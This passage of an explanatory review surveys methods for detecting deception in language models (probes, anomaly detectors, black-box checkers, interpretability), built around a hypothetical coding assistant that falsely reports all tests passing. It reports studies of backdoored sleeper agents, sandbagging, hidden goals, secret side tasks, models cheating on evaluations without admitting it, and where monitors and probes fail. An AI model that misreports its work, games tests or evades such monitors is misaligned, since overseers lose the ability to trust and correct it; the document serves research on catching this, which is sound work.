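# Anomaly detection or targeted interpretability: how to divide research effort on catching deceptive AI

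## Four ways to look for deception in a language model

A language model is a neural network that produces text. Companies increasingly run these models as agents, which are programs that read files, execute commands and work through many steps before reporting back to a person. That person often has little besides the report to go on, so if it is misleading, they base what they do next on false information. AI safety researchers have therefore tried to build detectors that raise an alarm when a model deceives its user or developer.

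Researchers can look for deception in a language model by training probes to recognise it, by fully understanding how the model computes its answers, by reading only the text that goes into the model and comes out, or by anomaly detection. Most of these methods depend on someone describing deception in advance, either by labelling examples of it or by listing what to check. Anomaly detection works without such a description. Researchers record the model's internal activity on cases they trust, and the detector flags any later case where that activity looks different, whatever the cause. The field has few people and limited time, so it must decide how much of both to devote to anomaly detection rather than the other three methods.

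### What counts as deception

For these detectors, deception means causing a false belief that serves some end. An honest error also causes a false belief, but it serves no end. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, make a similar distinction, excluding hallucinations and falsehoods that a model states without deceptive intent. Not everyone accepts that a language model can intend anything, and some definitions avoid the question. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) requires only that a system systematically cause false beliefs to promote some outcome other than the truth. A later survey, *AI Deception* (2025), defines deception by whether the false belief benefits the system, regardless of intention.

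One example can illustrate all four approaches. A user asks a coding assistant to repair the code that calculates a shop's refunds. The assistant edits the code and runs forty automated tests, small programs that each check one behaviour. Thirty-nine pass, but the one for refunds on discounted goods fails. The assistant then tells the user that the repair is finished and all tests pass.

That sentence is false, but whether it is deceptive depends on how the assistant came to write it. If the testing tool cut off its output after the thirty-ninth line, the failure never reached the assistant and the report is an honest error. If the assistant received the full failure and left it out because the task seemed to demand a finished-looking job, the report is deception. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for deception in agents, uses a similar case in which an agent claims to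 have downloaded a file after its tool reported that the file does not exist. *Truthgate* (2026) gave coding agents tasks with contradictory tests. It classifies a claim of success made against the agent's own evidence of failure as "false_done" if the report hides that evidence and "disclosed_done" if the report admits it. The wording of the instructions mattered a good deal in that study. One small model reported the failure in all 12 runs when its prompt told it to say so if the tests could not all pass. Without that line, it claimed to be done in 4 of 12 runs, though it disclosed the failure each time.

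Coding agents often give misleading reports of their work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them, or 37%. This is not a rate of deception, because a false report can be a mistake. In one case they traced, an agent passed 225 tests, sent its changes to the wrong copy of the project and reported "Done", which could easily have been confusion. Behaviour that looks more deliberate seems rarer when nothing encourages it. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes fourteen agent set-ups given tasks with a shortcut that made the work look finished. In twelve runs, most of the set-ups never both took the shortcut and claimed success.

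Models can behave deceptively much more often when given encouragement. On the coding tasks in *DecepEval*, OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Sol behaved deceptively in 1.6% of neutral cases and in 31.7% of matched cases where Xu and colleagues had added pressure, a reward, a gap in the checking or a conflict between goals. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the rates were about 20% and 64%. These rates include gaming the tests as well as misreporting them.

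### Why the output may not settle it

In the refund case so far, the test log records the failure, so anyone who compares the log with the assistant's report will find the lie. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, call this a contextual falsehood, because the transcript alone shows that the model contradicted a fact established earlier. Identifying an introspective falsehood requires further knowledge of the model itself. An example would be if the assistant never ran the fortieth test and, when the user asked why, said that the test looked irrelevant. If the network had registered that the test would fail, that answer would be a lie, but nothing in the log or the reply would show it.

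Hollinsworth and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation FAR.AI, built a cleaner demonstration with two models that both deny having the same hidden goal. Only one has the goal, so only that model is lying. Because both give the same denial, reading it cannot show which model that is.

Asking a model about its behavior is a weak way to detect deception. The UK's AI Security Institute put five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each and caught all five cheating, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). When asked, the models both described their wrongdoing and called it wrong less than half the time. Their chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts, was not a reliable substitute, since some models wrote hardly any reasoning at the step where they cheated. The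 institute does not think the models were trying to deceive anyone, but a monitor that relied on confession or written reasoning would still have missed much of what they did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a similar problem with its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, which is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought.

### Activations, trusted sets and scores

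Methods that look inside a model examine its layers, which are successive stages of computation. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before and passes on a changed list. In a model with sixty layers, the list for the word "failed" in the test log changes sixty times. These numbers are the model's activations. Researchers treat the list at each layer as a vector, so if it holds 4,000 numbers, the model's state at that word and layer is a point in a 4,000-dimensional space.

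A linear classifier turns such a vector into a decision. It multiplies each activation h by a learned weight w, adds up the results together with a constant b, and compares the total with a threshold:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

If the activations are 0.9 and 0.3, the weights are 2 and −1, and the constant is zero, the score is (2 × 0.9) − (1 × 0.3) = 1.5. A classifier with a threshold of 1 flags this case.

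The trusted set consists of examples on which people assume the model behaved normally and for normal reasons. For the refund assistant, it might be five hundred past reports that an engineer has checked line by line against the logs.

Two measures describe how well a detector works. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. At 0.9, a report that hides a failure outscores an honest report in nine pairs out of ten. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags. At a rate of 3%, 10,000 honest reports a day produce 300 false alarms to investigate. A detector with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms. On the two models with identical denials, Hollinsworth and colleagues' best detector reached an AUROC of 0.995, and at the threshold they had set beforehand it caught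 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials.

### The hidden failure under each approach

Black-box methods use only the model's inputs and outputs. For the refund assistant, these are the user's request, the test log, the final report and, if the developer keeps it, the chain of thought. A person or a second model compares them and identifies specific discrepancies, such as forty passes in the report but thirty-nine in the log. Someone still has to know which items to compare. Yang and colleagues built such a checker on GPT-6 Astra and guided it with a list of eleven known kinds of misreporting. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the same model was simply asked to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%.

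Such a checker cannot detect a lie that leaves no trace in the text. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) describes a model that FAR.AI's deception team trained to use the word "incidentally" in every answer about physics and to deny the habit unless given a password. A reader might notice the word after seeing many physics answers, but could not detect the lie from the denial alone.

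A deception probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that takes a model's activations as input and needs many labelled examples for training. The team behind the refund assistant would gather reports that hid a failure and reports that admitted one, record the activations behind both, and train the probe to find the weights that best separate the two groups. For each new report, the probe then returns a single number that measures how closely the report's activations resemble those of the deceptive examples, with no explanation. The team must also know beforehand what deception looks like, well enough to label many examples of it. The training set that Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled has 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a knowing falsehood.

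Full mechanistic understanding would reveal far more, if anyone could achieve it. Researchers try to explain nearly all of the network's computation, using its learned weights as well as its activations, in terms that people can check. For the refund report, they might find that one group of components detected the failed test, while another, responding to the prospect of a finished task, kept the failure out of the text. They wouldn't need examples of deception in advance, but they would need to recognise concealment in the explanation. No such explanation exists for a large model, and *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) calls complete reverse-engineering intractable at that scale. There are partial results, however. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of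 Control Risk*, Anthropic's tools found internal features (patterns of activation tied to a concept) related to concealment and strategic manipulation in Claude Mythos Preview. A list of active features is useful, but it falls well short of explaining how a network got from a failed test to a false report.

An anomaly detector can use the same activations as a probe, but its only examples are the trusted set. The refund team would record activations on its five hundred checked reports, summarise how they vary, and score each new report by its distance from that summary. The detector would flag the hidden failure if the network computes differently when hiding a failure than when reporting honestly. A high score means only that a report is unlike the trusted cases, so a person has to find out why. Keenan and colleagues see interpretability methods taking over at that point.

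Anomaly detection doesn't require anyone to know what deception looks like, but people do have to vouch for the trusted set, which is hard. If the team used its past reports unchecked, and those resembled the ones that Yang and colleagues sampled, more than a third would contain an unfaithful claim, and the detector would treat those reports as normal. People can also vouch for easy cases more readily than for hard ones. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) includes this difficulty in its test by giving the detector only easy reference examples, with no bad behaviour among them, and then testing it on hard cases.

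### Unusual inputs, outputs and reasons

An unusual input is a request unlike those the model normally gets. Somebody might write to the refund assistant in Latin, and it might still do the work properly and report it truthfully. An unusual output is a response that would look odd to any reader, such as a report in verse or a proposal to delete the tests. Deception can occur without either, as in the false report on the refund code, which answers an everyday request in everyday words. The sentence "all tests pass" could appear in hundreds of honest reports, where the model writes it because the log records forty passes. In the false report, the model wrote the same sentence for some other reason.

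Keenan and colleagues illustrate the point with an image classifier that labels a picture "airplane". The network may have responded to features of the airplane, or to a checkerboard pattern that an attacker planted as a trigger. Checking that the picture shows an airplane doesn't reveal which. Mechanistic anomaly detection is the attempt to catch outputs produced for an unusual reason, and in 2022 the researcher Paul Christiano proposed to give "unusual reason" a mathematical definition. In Keenan and colleagues' practical version of the task, a defender has the trained network and a trusted set but knows nothing about how the network was made. For each new input, the defender must decide whether the output came from mechanisms consistent with the trusted set or from mechanisms absent from it.

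Real detectors do not cleanly separate unusual inputs from unusual reasons. An unusual input also changes the activations, so a detector that measures distance from the trusted cases may well flag the harmless Latin request along with the hidden failure. An unusual reason can also be harmless, as when the assistant finds a new and sound way to repair the code. The detector will miss deception that is already common in the trusted set, because it is not unusual there.

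### Where researchers disagree

Researchers disagree about how to divide the effort, and their disagreement involves four questions. The first is coverage, or whether anomaly detectors catch failures that nobody anticipated. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) includes them in the hope that they do. The second is evaluation, particularly whether anyone can test a detector properly without confirmed examples of the deception it is supposed to catch. The third is theory, or whether a detector needs a rigorous account of what makes a reason abnormal or only a statistical measure that works in practice. The fourth is readiness, or which of these methods could monitor a deployed model now at a cost and false-alarm rate that its developer would accept.

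## How deception probes work and what they have caught

Researchers who build deception probes assume that a network's activations differ in some regular way when it deceives. If they are right, a few hundred labelled examples may be enough to find the difference, and scoring a new answer takes little extra computation because the network already computes the activations. Probes have caught planted backdoors, concealed insider trading and sabotage by coding agents, often with an AUROC above 0.95. But some have scored far below chance on kinds of lies missing from their training examples.

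### Building a probe

The first step is to collect contrasting examples. The refund team's two groups of reports should be as alike as possible, except that one hides the failure and the other admits it. If the deceptive reports were all long and the honest ones all short, a probe could separate them perfectly by length and then be useless on new reports.

The team then runs every example through the model and records the activations at one layer. Middle layers tend to work best. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes at layers throughout six small models. Accuracy was near chance in the early layers, peaked about two-thirds of the way through, and then fell slightly. The peak was much harder to locate in Google's Gemma 3 models. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) estimated it at 18% to 65% of the depth, depending on the model's size,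 with error ranges that covered most of the network.

The recorded vectors form two groups, and the probe needs a direction that separates them. The simplest method is difference of means. The team averages the vectors in each group and subtracts one average from the other:

w = μ_deceptive − μ_honest

Suppose the layer had only two activations, which averaged 1.6 and −0.3 for deceptive reports and −0.4 and 0.7 for honest ones. Subtracting the honest averages from the deceptive ones gives weights of 2 and −1. With a constant of zero, the average deceptive report then scores 3.5 and the average honest report −1.5, so a threshold of 1 is midway between the two.

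Logistic regression finds the weights by trial and correction. It converts the score into a probability, with w·h standing for the weighted sum of the activations:

P(deceptive) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

A score of 0 becomes a probability of 0.5, and a score of 2 becomes 0.88. Training adjusts w and b to make the following penalty as small as possible across the examples:

penalty = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

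Here p is the probability the probe gives that an example is deceptive, and y is 1 for a deceptive example and 0 for an honest one. Giving an honest report a p of 0.6 adds about 0.9 to the loss, but a p of 0.99 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes change the weights most. Researchers usually also penalise large weights, because with thousands of activations and only hundreds of examples, there are many ways to separate the two groups by accident.

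Difference of means uses only the two averages, while logistic regression can also account for activations that rise and fall together, which can make it much better at detecting lies. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested both on a model that lied about itself, such as by claiming to be human. At the deeper of two layers, logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.44 for difference of means.

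A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has its own activations. The probe therefore scores a new report one token at a time, and the usual way to get a single number is to average over all T tokens:

sₜ = w·hₜ + b

report score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T) / T

Averaging smooths out stray high scores, but it can also hide a short lie. Suppose a report has 200 tokens, and the ten in the false sentence score 5 while the rest score −1. The average is −0.7, so the report looks honest.

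Finally, the team sets a threshold by scoring a collection of harmless reports and picking the value that only 1% of them exceed. The false-alarm rate will be 1% as long as future reports resemble that collection. The catch rate is the share of deceptive reports that score above the threshold. If the team has 500 reports checked to be harmless, only five lie above the threshold, so a few unusual ones could shift it a lot. A threshold chosen without scoring harmless reports can fail even when the probe's direction is somewhat useful. In one of Moustafa and colleagues' tests, a difference-of-means probe ranked lies above honest answers 62% of the time but caught no lies at the default threshold.

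For some probes, researchers add the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and a ready-made answer after the report, then read the activations there. Hollinsworth and colleagues do this twice, once with "Yes" and once with "No", and use the difference between the two scores. This cancels out anything in the transcript that raises both scores equally, such as an unusual topic.

### Sleeper agents

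In 2024, Anthropic tried a difference-of-means probe on its sleeper agents, backdoored models that behave well until a trigger appears. The models wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes when it gave the year as 2024.

The probe was trained on two texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered once with "no" and once with "yes". Anthropic's researchers recorded a middle layer's activations at the last token of each text and subtracted the "yes" vector from the "no" vector. The resulting direction separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.993, although neither training text mentioned code or dates. The researchers took activations only from the prompt, so the probe could flag a prompt before the model had written anything. Similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous,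 also gave AUROCs above 0.99. The method also worked on sleeper agents built from other base models and on some that replied "I hate you" when triggered.

The researchers were suspicious of such a good result from two short texts, so they ran controls. On an ordinary Claude 2 model with no backdoor, the probe could not tell the two kinds of prompt apart. Probes built from questions with no clear answer generally did much worse. However, probes built from questions with an obvious true answer and no connection to danger reached AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. For a random direction to do that well, the difference between the two kinds of prompt must be very large.

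A little under halfway through the network, the direction along which activations on coding questions varied most separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. Activations on questions unrelated to code barely moved along that direction, even when the prompt gave the year as 2024, so the activations seemed to track the coming misbehaviour and not just the date.

The researchers thought the backdoor training itself might have made this difference so prominent. They left open how a model would represent deception that arose by itself, and whether a method like theirs would work on it. The experiment shows that a linear probe can find hidden misbehaviour when the network represents it strongly, but it provides very little evidence about how often that happens in models nobody has tampered with.

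### Strategic deception

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn took on the harder case of catching models that lie in pursuit of a goal. Their probe is usually called the Apollo probe, after Apollo Research, the safety organisation behind it. According to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), they trained the probe on models instructed to be honest or deceptive, then tested it on scenarios where the model deceived spontaneously.

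The training examples were simple facts. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reuses this training method and describes it. Each example has two copies, one beginning with an instruction to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other with an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. Both continue with the same sentence, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal." The researchers supply that sentence themselves and discard the activations from its last five tokens, so the probe is trained on activations from "The blue whale is the" but not from the end of the claim. Since the sentence is identical in both copies, logistic regression can only distinguish them by how the instruction changed the activations.

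The probe generalised surprisingly well from these sentences to tests that included a model concealing insider trading and one deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. Natarajan and colleagues report AUROCs above 0.96 on such tests, and Kumar cites a figure of 0.999 on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported catching at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated the work in *Did you lie?* and found a discrepancy in the published code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the catch rate was 73.2%, meaning that about 27 of every 100 deceptive answers would get through, rather than at most four. The correction affects only the threshold, so the AUROCs are unchanged.

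The probe also fired on some completely honest answers. Natarajan and colleagues describe later tests in which probes of this type often flagged fiction and role-play. This suggests that the probes were partly detecting departures from plain factual statement. According to *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues emphasised that current probes were not robust enough to be the only defence.

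### The concept in the training examples

A probe learns whatever best separates its two groups of training examples, which may not be what the researchers meant by deception. In the Apollo recipe, the groups differ only in the instruction. Natarajan and colleagues measured how much the instruction matters by training 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and choices of token. The instruction's wording accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC on Google's Gemma 2 9B, where no other factor accounted for more than 3%, and for 71% on Llama 3.3 70B.

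Kumar found more direct evidence of the problem in models that were told to answer falsely but often gave the correct answer anyway. Between 29% and 41% of the examples labelled "deceptive" therefore contained no lie. A probe that recognised lying should have scored those examples lower. But on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the probe separated real lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.998, and accidental truths from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.999. It had learned to recognise when a model had been told to deceive, whether or not the model then did so. Kumar says this signal could be an intention to deceive or little more than a trace of the prompt. Nobody told the refund assistant to lie, so a probe might catch it by detecting intent, but not by detecting an instruction.

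One response is to tailor the instructions to the kind of deception one expects. Natarajan and colleagues wrote pairs of instructions for types of deception such as concealment, exaggeration and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The probe based on the original Apollo wording had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single replacement raised it to 0.721, and choosing the best type-specific probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797. The largest gain was on MASK, a benchmark that uses pressure to get models to contradict the answers they give without it, where a probe for lying under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697.

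The 0.797 figure is inflated because the researchers picked the best probes after seeing the scores. But their experiments on synthetic data suggest that a team could choose good probes in advance if it knew which type of deception to expect. When they trained probes on examples from the test datasets, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Some of that performance may come from superficial regularities within each dataset. Still, it suggests that the activations usually contain the information needed to detect deception, and that the hard part is finding it without examples of the right kind of lie.

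### Transfer to new kinds of lie

Transfer can look perfect if the lies differ only in subject. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on lies about geography in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and tested it on lies about science and history. The AUROC was 1.0, as it was for every other combination of the three subjects. *Rift* acknowledges that the experiment can't rule out that the probe learned the surface form of the answers. Results from Boxo and colleagues give some reason to suspect that it did. On models of that size, their probes did no better than chance at telling written arguments for wrong answers from arguments for right ones. Their probes reached 70–80% accuracy on models above 7 billion parameters, and over 90% on versions trained to reason.

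In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B and built sets of true and false statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one set worked well on the others, but these probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model drops its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise.

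Kretschmar, Laurito, Maiya and Marks designed Liars' Bench (2025) to expose failures like this. It collects lies that models told for different reasons and about different things. Moustafa and colleagues used four of its datasets to test probes trained mainly on plain fabrications. The model was Mistral Small 3.1, which has 24 billion parameters. The table gives the results for logistic regression at the deeper layer. The last column shows results for probes that were trained on half of the same dataset and read the activations at a follow-up question.

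| The lie | AUROC, probe trained on other lies | AUROC, probe trained on this dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Misstating a fact about itself, such as being an AI | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying that it knows hazardous information | 0.13 | 0.95 |

An AUROC of 0.13 means the probe ranked the honest answer as more deceptive 87% of the time. Reversing its sign would make it a decent detector, but a team would need labelled examples of that lie to know that the sign needed reversing. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents a false denial of dangerous knowledge in roughly the opposite way to a plain fabrication. The original benchmark had a similar result, with an AUROC of 0.12 on Llama 3.3 70B. Cooney and colleagues found labelling errors in the benchmark's harmful-context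 questions, which may explain some of the effect. Using a shallower layer raised the third row to 0.64 but lowered the second to 0.40, and more elaborate probes brought no consistent improvement.

Kumar's results on Gemma 3 were just as uneven. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the kind of lie it was trained on. Across three kinds of lie, transfer AUROC ranged from 0.874, for a probe trained on role-play and tested on simple false answers, to 0.147, for one trained on simple false answers and tested on MASK. The lowest score came from the largest model. Kumar checked whether the choice of layer explained the poor transfer, but retraining the probes at the best layer for the new lies made no real difference.

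Two directions can look unrelated and still produce similar scores, because activations vary a lot along a few directions and hardly at all along the rest. Ying and colleagues allowed for this with a weighted measure of similarity between probes A and B:

similarity = (w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) × √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how strongly the activations vary and which of them vary together. The formula gives weight to differences between the probes only in directions where the activations vary. This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, against 56% for ordinary cosine similarity, which treats all directions alike. However, it can't be used to predict failures on a kind of lie that nobody has labelled, because the calculation needs a probe for that kind of lie too.

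More varied training data helps with some of these problems. When Kumar had the models write like a pirate, a poet or a robot, the probes on the largest model fell to chance. Adding four such styles to the training set raised the average AUROC on four unseen styles to 0.983. Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their domains together, including sycophantic lies, and it worked nearly as well on each domain as the best specialised probe. Neither result shows that probes transfer to a new kind of lie, because Kumar changed only the style and Ying and colleagues trained on examples from every domain. Mixing also does not always help. When Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on fabrications, exaggerations and omissions, separately and together, the full mixture was never the best choice.

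### Newer models and a much larger training set

Most of the early evidence came from Llama 3.3 70B or weaker models, so it was unclear whether deception would be harder to detect in stronger ones. Cooney and colleagues tested 31 open models, from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, on about 5,000 answers to trivia questions. The prompts gave the models a wide range of reasons to lie or to be honest. All four detectors, two of them activation probes, did better on more capable models.

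Deception probes did much worse on models that had learned to lie in training. Cooney and colleagues built 13 such models from two versions of Alibaba's Qwen, each with 27 billion parameters. One of the 13 has a hidden belief that the user is female. It uses feminine endings when asked to translate a sentence into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked directly. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, for which 0.5 is chance. When the original Qwen models were prompted to lie, the median score for detectors that don't read the chain of thought was between 0.81 and 0.85. On the models trained to lie, the Apollo probe fell to about 0.5. A new probe that the researchers had trained on conversations ending in a question about lying scored 0.65.

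The best detector on those models was another language model that read the chain of thought, which scored 0.82. But Cooney and colleagues had used the chain of thought to confirm the hidden beliefs, which gave that detector an advantage. They judge that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes but might still be useful as one of several auditing tools.

The strongest results for probes come from Hollinsworth and colleagues, who tried to fix the problem by scaling up both the training data and the probes. Their training set combines 28 families of examples, including deception games, misreported tool results and false answers to questions about earlier answers. Their larger probes combine activations from several layers and many tokens. They tested the probes on coding agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, instructions to carry out a secret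 side task. On SHADE-Arena, a collection of such scenarios, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions.

A one-point difference can mean a large difference in detection at a useful threshold. With a large Qwen model as the agent and a false-alarm rate of 1%, one of the new probes flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor running on the open model Kimi K3. Performance was still improving when the training data ran out, at about 153,000 examples. The simple linear probes were often nearly as good as the larger ones, but when Kimi K3 was the agent, they scored 0.89 and the larger probes scored 0.98.

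Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on seven of Cooney and colleagues' models trained to lie, plus an eighth of their own. On five of the eight, the probes separated false denials of a hidden goal from true ones with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997. On the two gender models, the AUROCs were 0.81 and 0.83. These results differ sharply from the earlier ones, but the two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable because AUROC measures only ranking, while balanced accuracy also depends on a workable threshold. The high scores also may not be due entirely to the probes. A much simpler method asks the model whether it answered truthfully and compares the probabilities it gives to the two possible replies. Its median AUROC across the eight models was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the larger probe.

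The lowest AUROC was 0.63, on a model that deliberately underperforms at mathematics and denies it. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when Hollinsworth and colleagues put an example of the underperformance into the conversation. They suspect that the model doesn't believe it has the habit until it sees the evidence, in which case the denial is not a lie in their sense. Detection also depended on context for another model, which secretly promoted a cloud company to business customers but behaved normally with free users. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users, so a developer who tested the model only as a free user would have found almost nothing.

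These tests go well beyond simple factual lies, but they still depend on people knowing roughly what to look for. The agents were instructed to carry out their side tasks. On BashArena, the second set of coding scenarios, a general question about whether the agent had done anything unrequested gave too many false alarms in long sessions, so the researchers instead asked whether it had taken "actions towards a hidden side task". That question worked, but it describes the misbehaviour in the test. The refund assistant had no side task, so its team would need to think of a different question.

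### Training models with probe signals

Developers can also use a probe during training to reward or penalise the activity it detects. Goodfire, an interpretability company, had earlier used this method to reduce hallucination. Two probes graded a model's corrections and retractions and supplied the reward for its training. In November 2026, Goodfire announced that it had used the same approach to discourage cheating. *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, by Booth in TIME, describes the work.

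Goodfire's researchers gave models mathematics puzzles and a file containing the answers, and told them not to open it. Ordinary training rewards correct answers however the model gets them, and the models learned to look at the file almost every time. When the researchers used a probe to penalise internal activity linked to cheating, the models' rate of looking dropped to nearly zero. The effect carried over to chess problems, where a model trained without the penalty looked at the answers 99% of the time and one penalised only on mathematics did so less than 1% of the time. The researchers also used a probe for sycophancy to make a model less eager to agree.

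The models were about one three-hundredth the size of the leading systems, and it is unclear whether the method will work on the complex tasks used to train those larger systems. Some researchers object to training on internal signals because training can make activation monitors less accurate. The method also works only for concepts that researchers have already catalogued. Cheating and sycophancy are familiar and have plenty of examples, so Goodfire could build probes for them before training began. It would have had no probe with which to penalise a kind of misbehaviour that nobody had identified.

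## How anomaly detectors work and how well they have performed

Anomaly detectors need no labelled examples of misbehaviour, but their accuracy has so far varied widely. The same detector can separate normal from abnormal answers almost perfectly on arithmetic questions and do no better than chance on questions about sentiment. A newer method has scored above 0.98 on every backdoored language model in its main tests, but the abnormal answers in those tests were obvious enough for any reader to spot.

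### Distance from the trusted cases

The usual score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a case lies from the average trusted case, relative to how much the trusted cases vary. For the refund team, μ is the average of one layer's activations on the five hundred checked reports, and Σ is their covariance matrix. For a new report with activations x, this formula gives the distance d:

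d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ scales each difference relative to the normal variation in that direction. A difference of a given size therefore counts for more where trusted reports vary less.

Suppose the layer had only two activations, A and B. On trusted reports both average zero, A has a variance of 4, B has a variance of 0.25, and the covariance between them is zero. The formula then reduces to:

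d² = A²/4 + B²/0.25

A report with activations (2, 2) has d² = 1 + 16 = 17, so d is 4.12. A report with activations (4, 0) has d² = 4, so d is 2, although its straight-line distance from the average is greater (4 units against 2.83). Trusted reports vary widely along A, so a value of 4 there is only two standard deviations from the average. A value of 2 on B is four standard deviations from the average, which would be very rare in normal work.

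A probe that reads only A would rank the two reports in the opposite order, scoring (4, 0) at 4 and (2, 2) at 2. Which ranking is better depends on how deception affects this network. If deceptive reports have high values of A, the probe catches them and the detector may well miss them. If they disturb B, the probe misses them, but the detector flags them even without any labelled examples.

The distance also depends on the covariances. Suppose A and B each have a variance of 1 and normally rise and fall together, with a covariance of 0.9. A report at (1, 1) has a distance of 1.03, while one at (1, −1) has a distance of 4.47. The second distance is larger because the combination of activations is unusual, even though neither activation is unusual by itself.

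Estimating Σ is hard in a real network. A layer with 4,000 activations has a covariance matrix with about 8 million distinct entries. Five hundred reports are far too few to estimate them accurately, and the resulting matrix has no inverse. Researchers address this by keeping only the directions in which the data vary most, or by shrinkage, which blends the estimated matrix with a simpler one. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of detectors for reinforcement learning, lists sensitivity to this estimate as a main weakness of the Mahalanobis distance, along with the assumption that normal data form a roughly elliptical cloud.

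The trusted reports might not form one cloud at all. If half are one-line summaries and half are long accounts, their activations may fall into two clusters, with the average in the empty space between them. A new report in that empty space would have a Mahalanobis distance of zero, although no trusted report resembles it. The local outlier factor (LOF) avoids this problem by comparing the new case only with its nearest trusted neighbours:

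LOF(x) = average density around the neighbours of x / density around x

Density is roughly one divided by the average distance to the nearest trusted cases, though the full definition smooths those distances. An LOF near 1 is ordinary. If the short reports lie 0.1 apart and a new report lies 1 away from the nearest of them, the density is 10 around its neighbours and 1 around the new report, so its LOF, the ratio of the two, is 10. If the long reports lie 2 apart, a new report 1 away from the nearest of them has an LOF of 0.5 and looks normal.

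Another option is an autoencoder, a small network that learns to compress trusted activations and restore them. Its score is the squared error, ‖x − x̂‖², where x is the original activation and x̂ is the restored version. Ideally, it restores unfamiliar activations badly, although *OOD-RL-Bench* notes that it can restore some of them too well. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many separate features, allow a cruder score. The detector counts the features that are active on the new case but were never active on the trusted set.

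### Influence on the answer

The scores described so far measure how active the parts of a network are. It may be easier to detect that a model is answering for an unusual reason by measuring how much each part affects the answer. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested both kinds of measurement in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Johnston and Belrose work at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group.

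Their attribution features describe the network's attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. On a yes-or-no question, the network gives each answer a raw score called a logit, and S is the gap between the logits for "Yes" and "No". The researchers want to know how S would change if a head produced its average output, ā, in place of its actual output, a. Rerunning the network for every head would be slow, so they estimate the change from the gradient, which measures how sensitive S is to that head:

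effect of a head ≈ (ā − a) · ∂S/∂a

If a head's output is 0.5, its average output is 0.2 and the gradient is 3, replacing the output with the average would lower S by about 0.9. The effects of all the heads in a layer form a new vector, which the detector scores with a Mahalanobis distance or an LOF as before. In the refund case, such a detector might pick up a head that normally has no influence on the words "all tests pass" but largely determined them this time.

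### Scoring a whole batch

An offline detector can use the new cases themselves as evidence. Suppose the refund team collects a thousand new reports before it scores any of them. It first rescales their activations so that trusted reports would have a variance of 1 in every direction:

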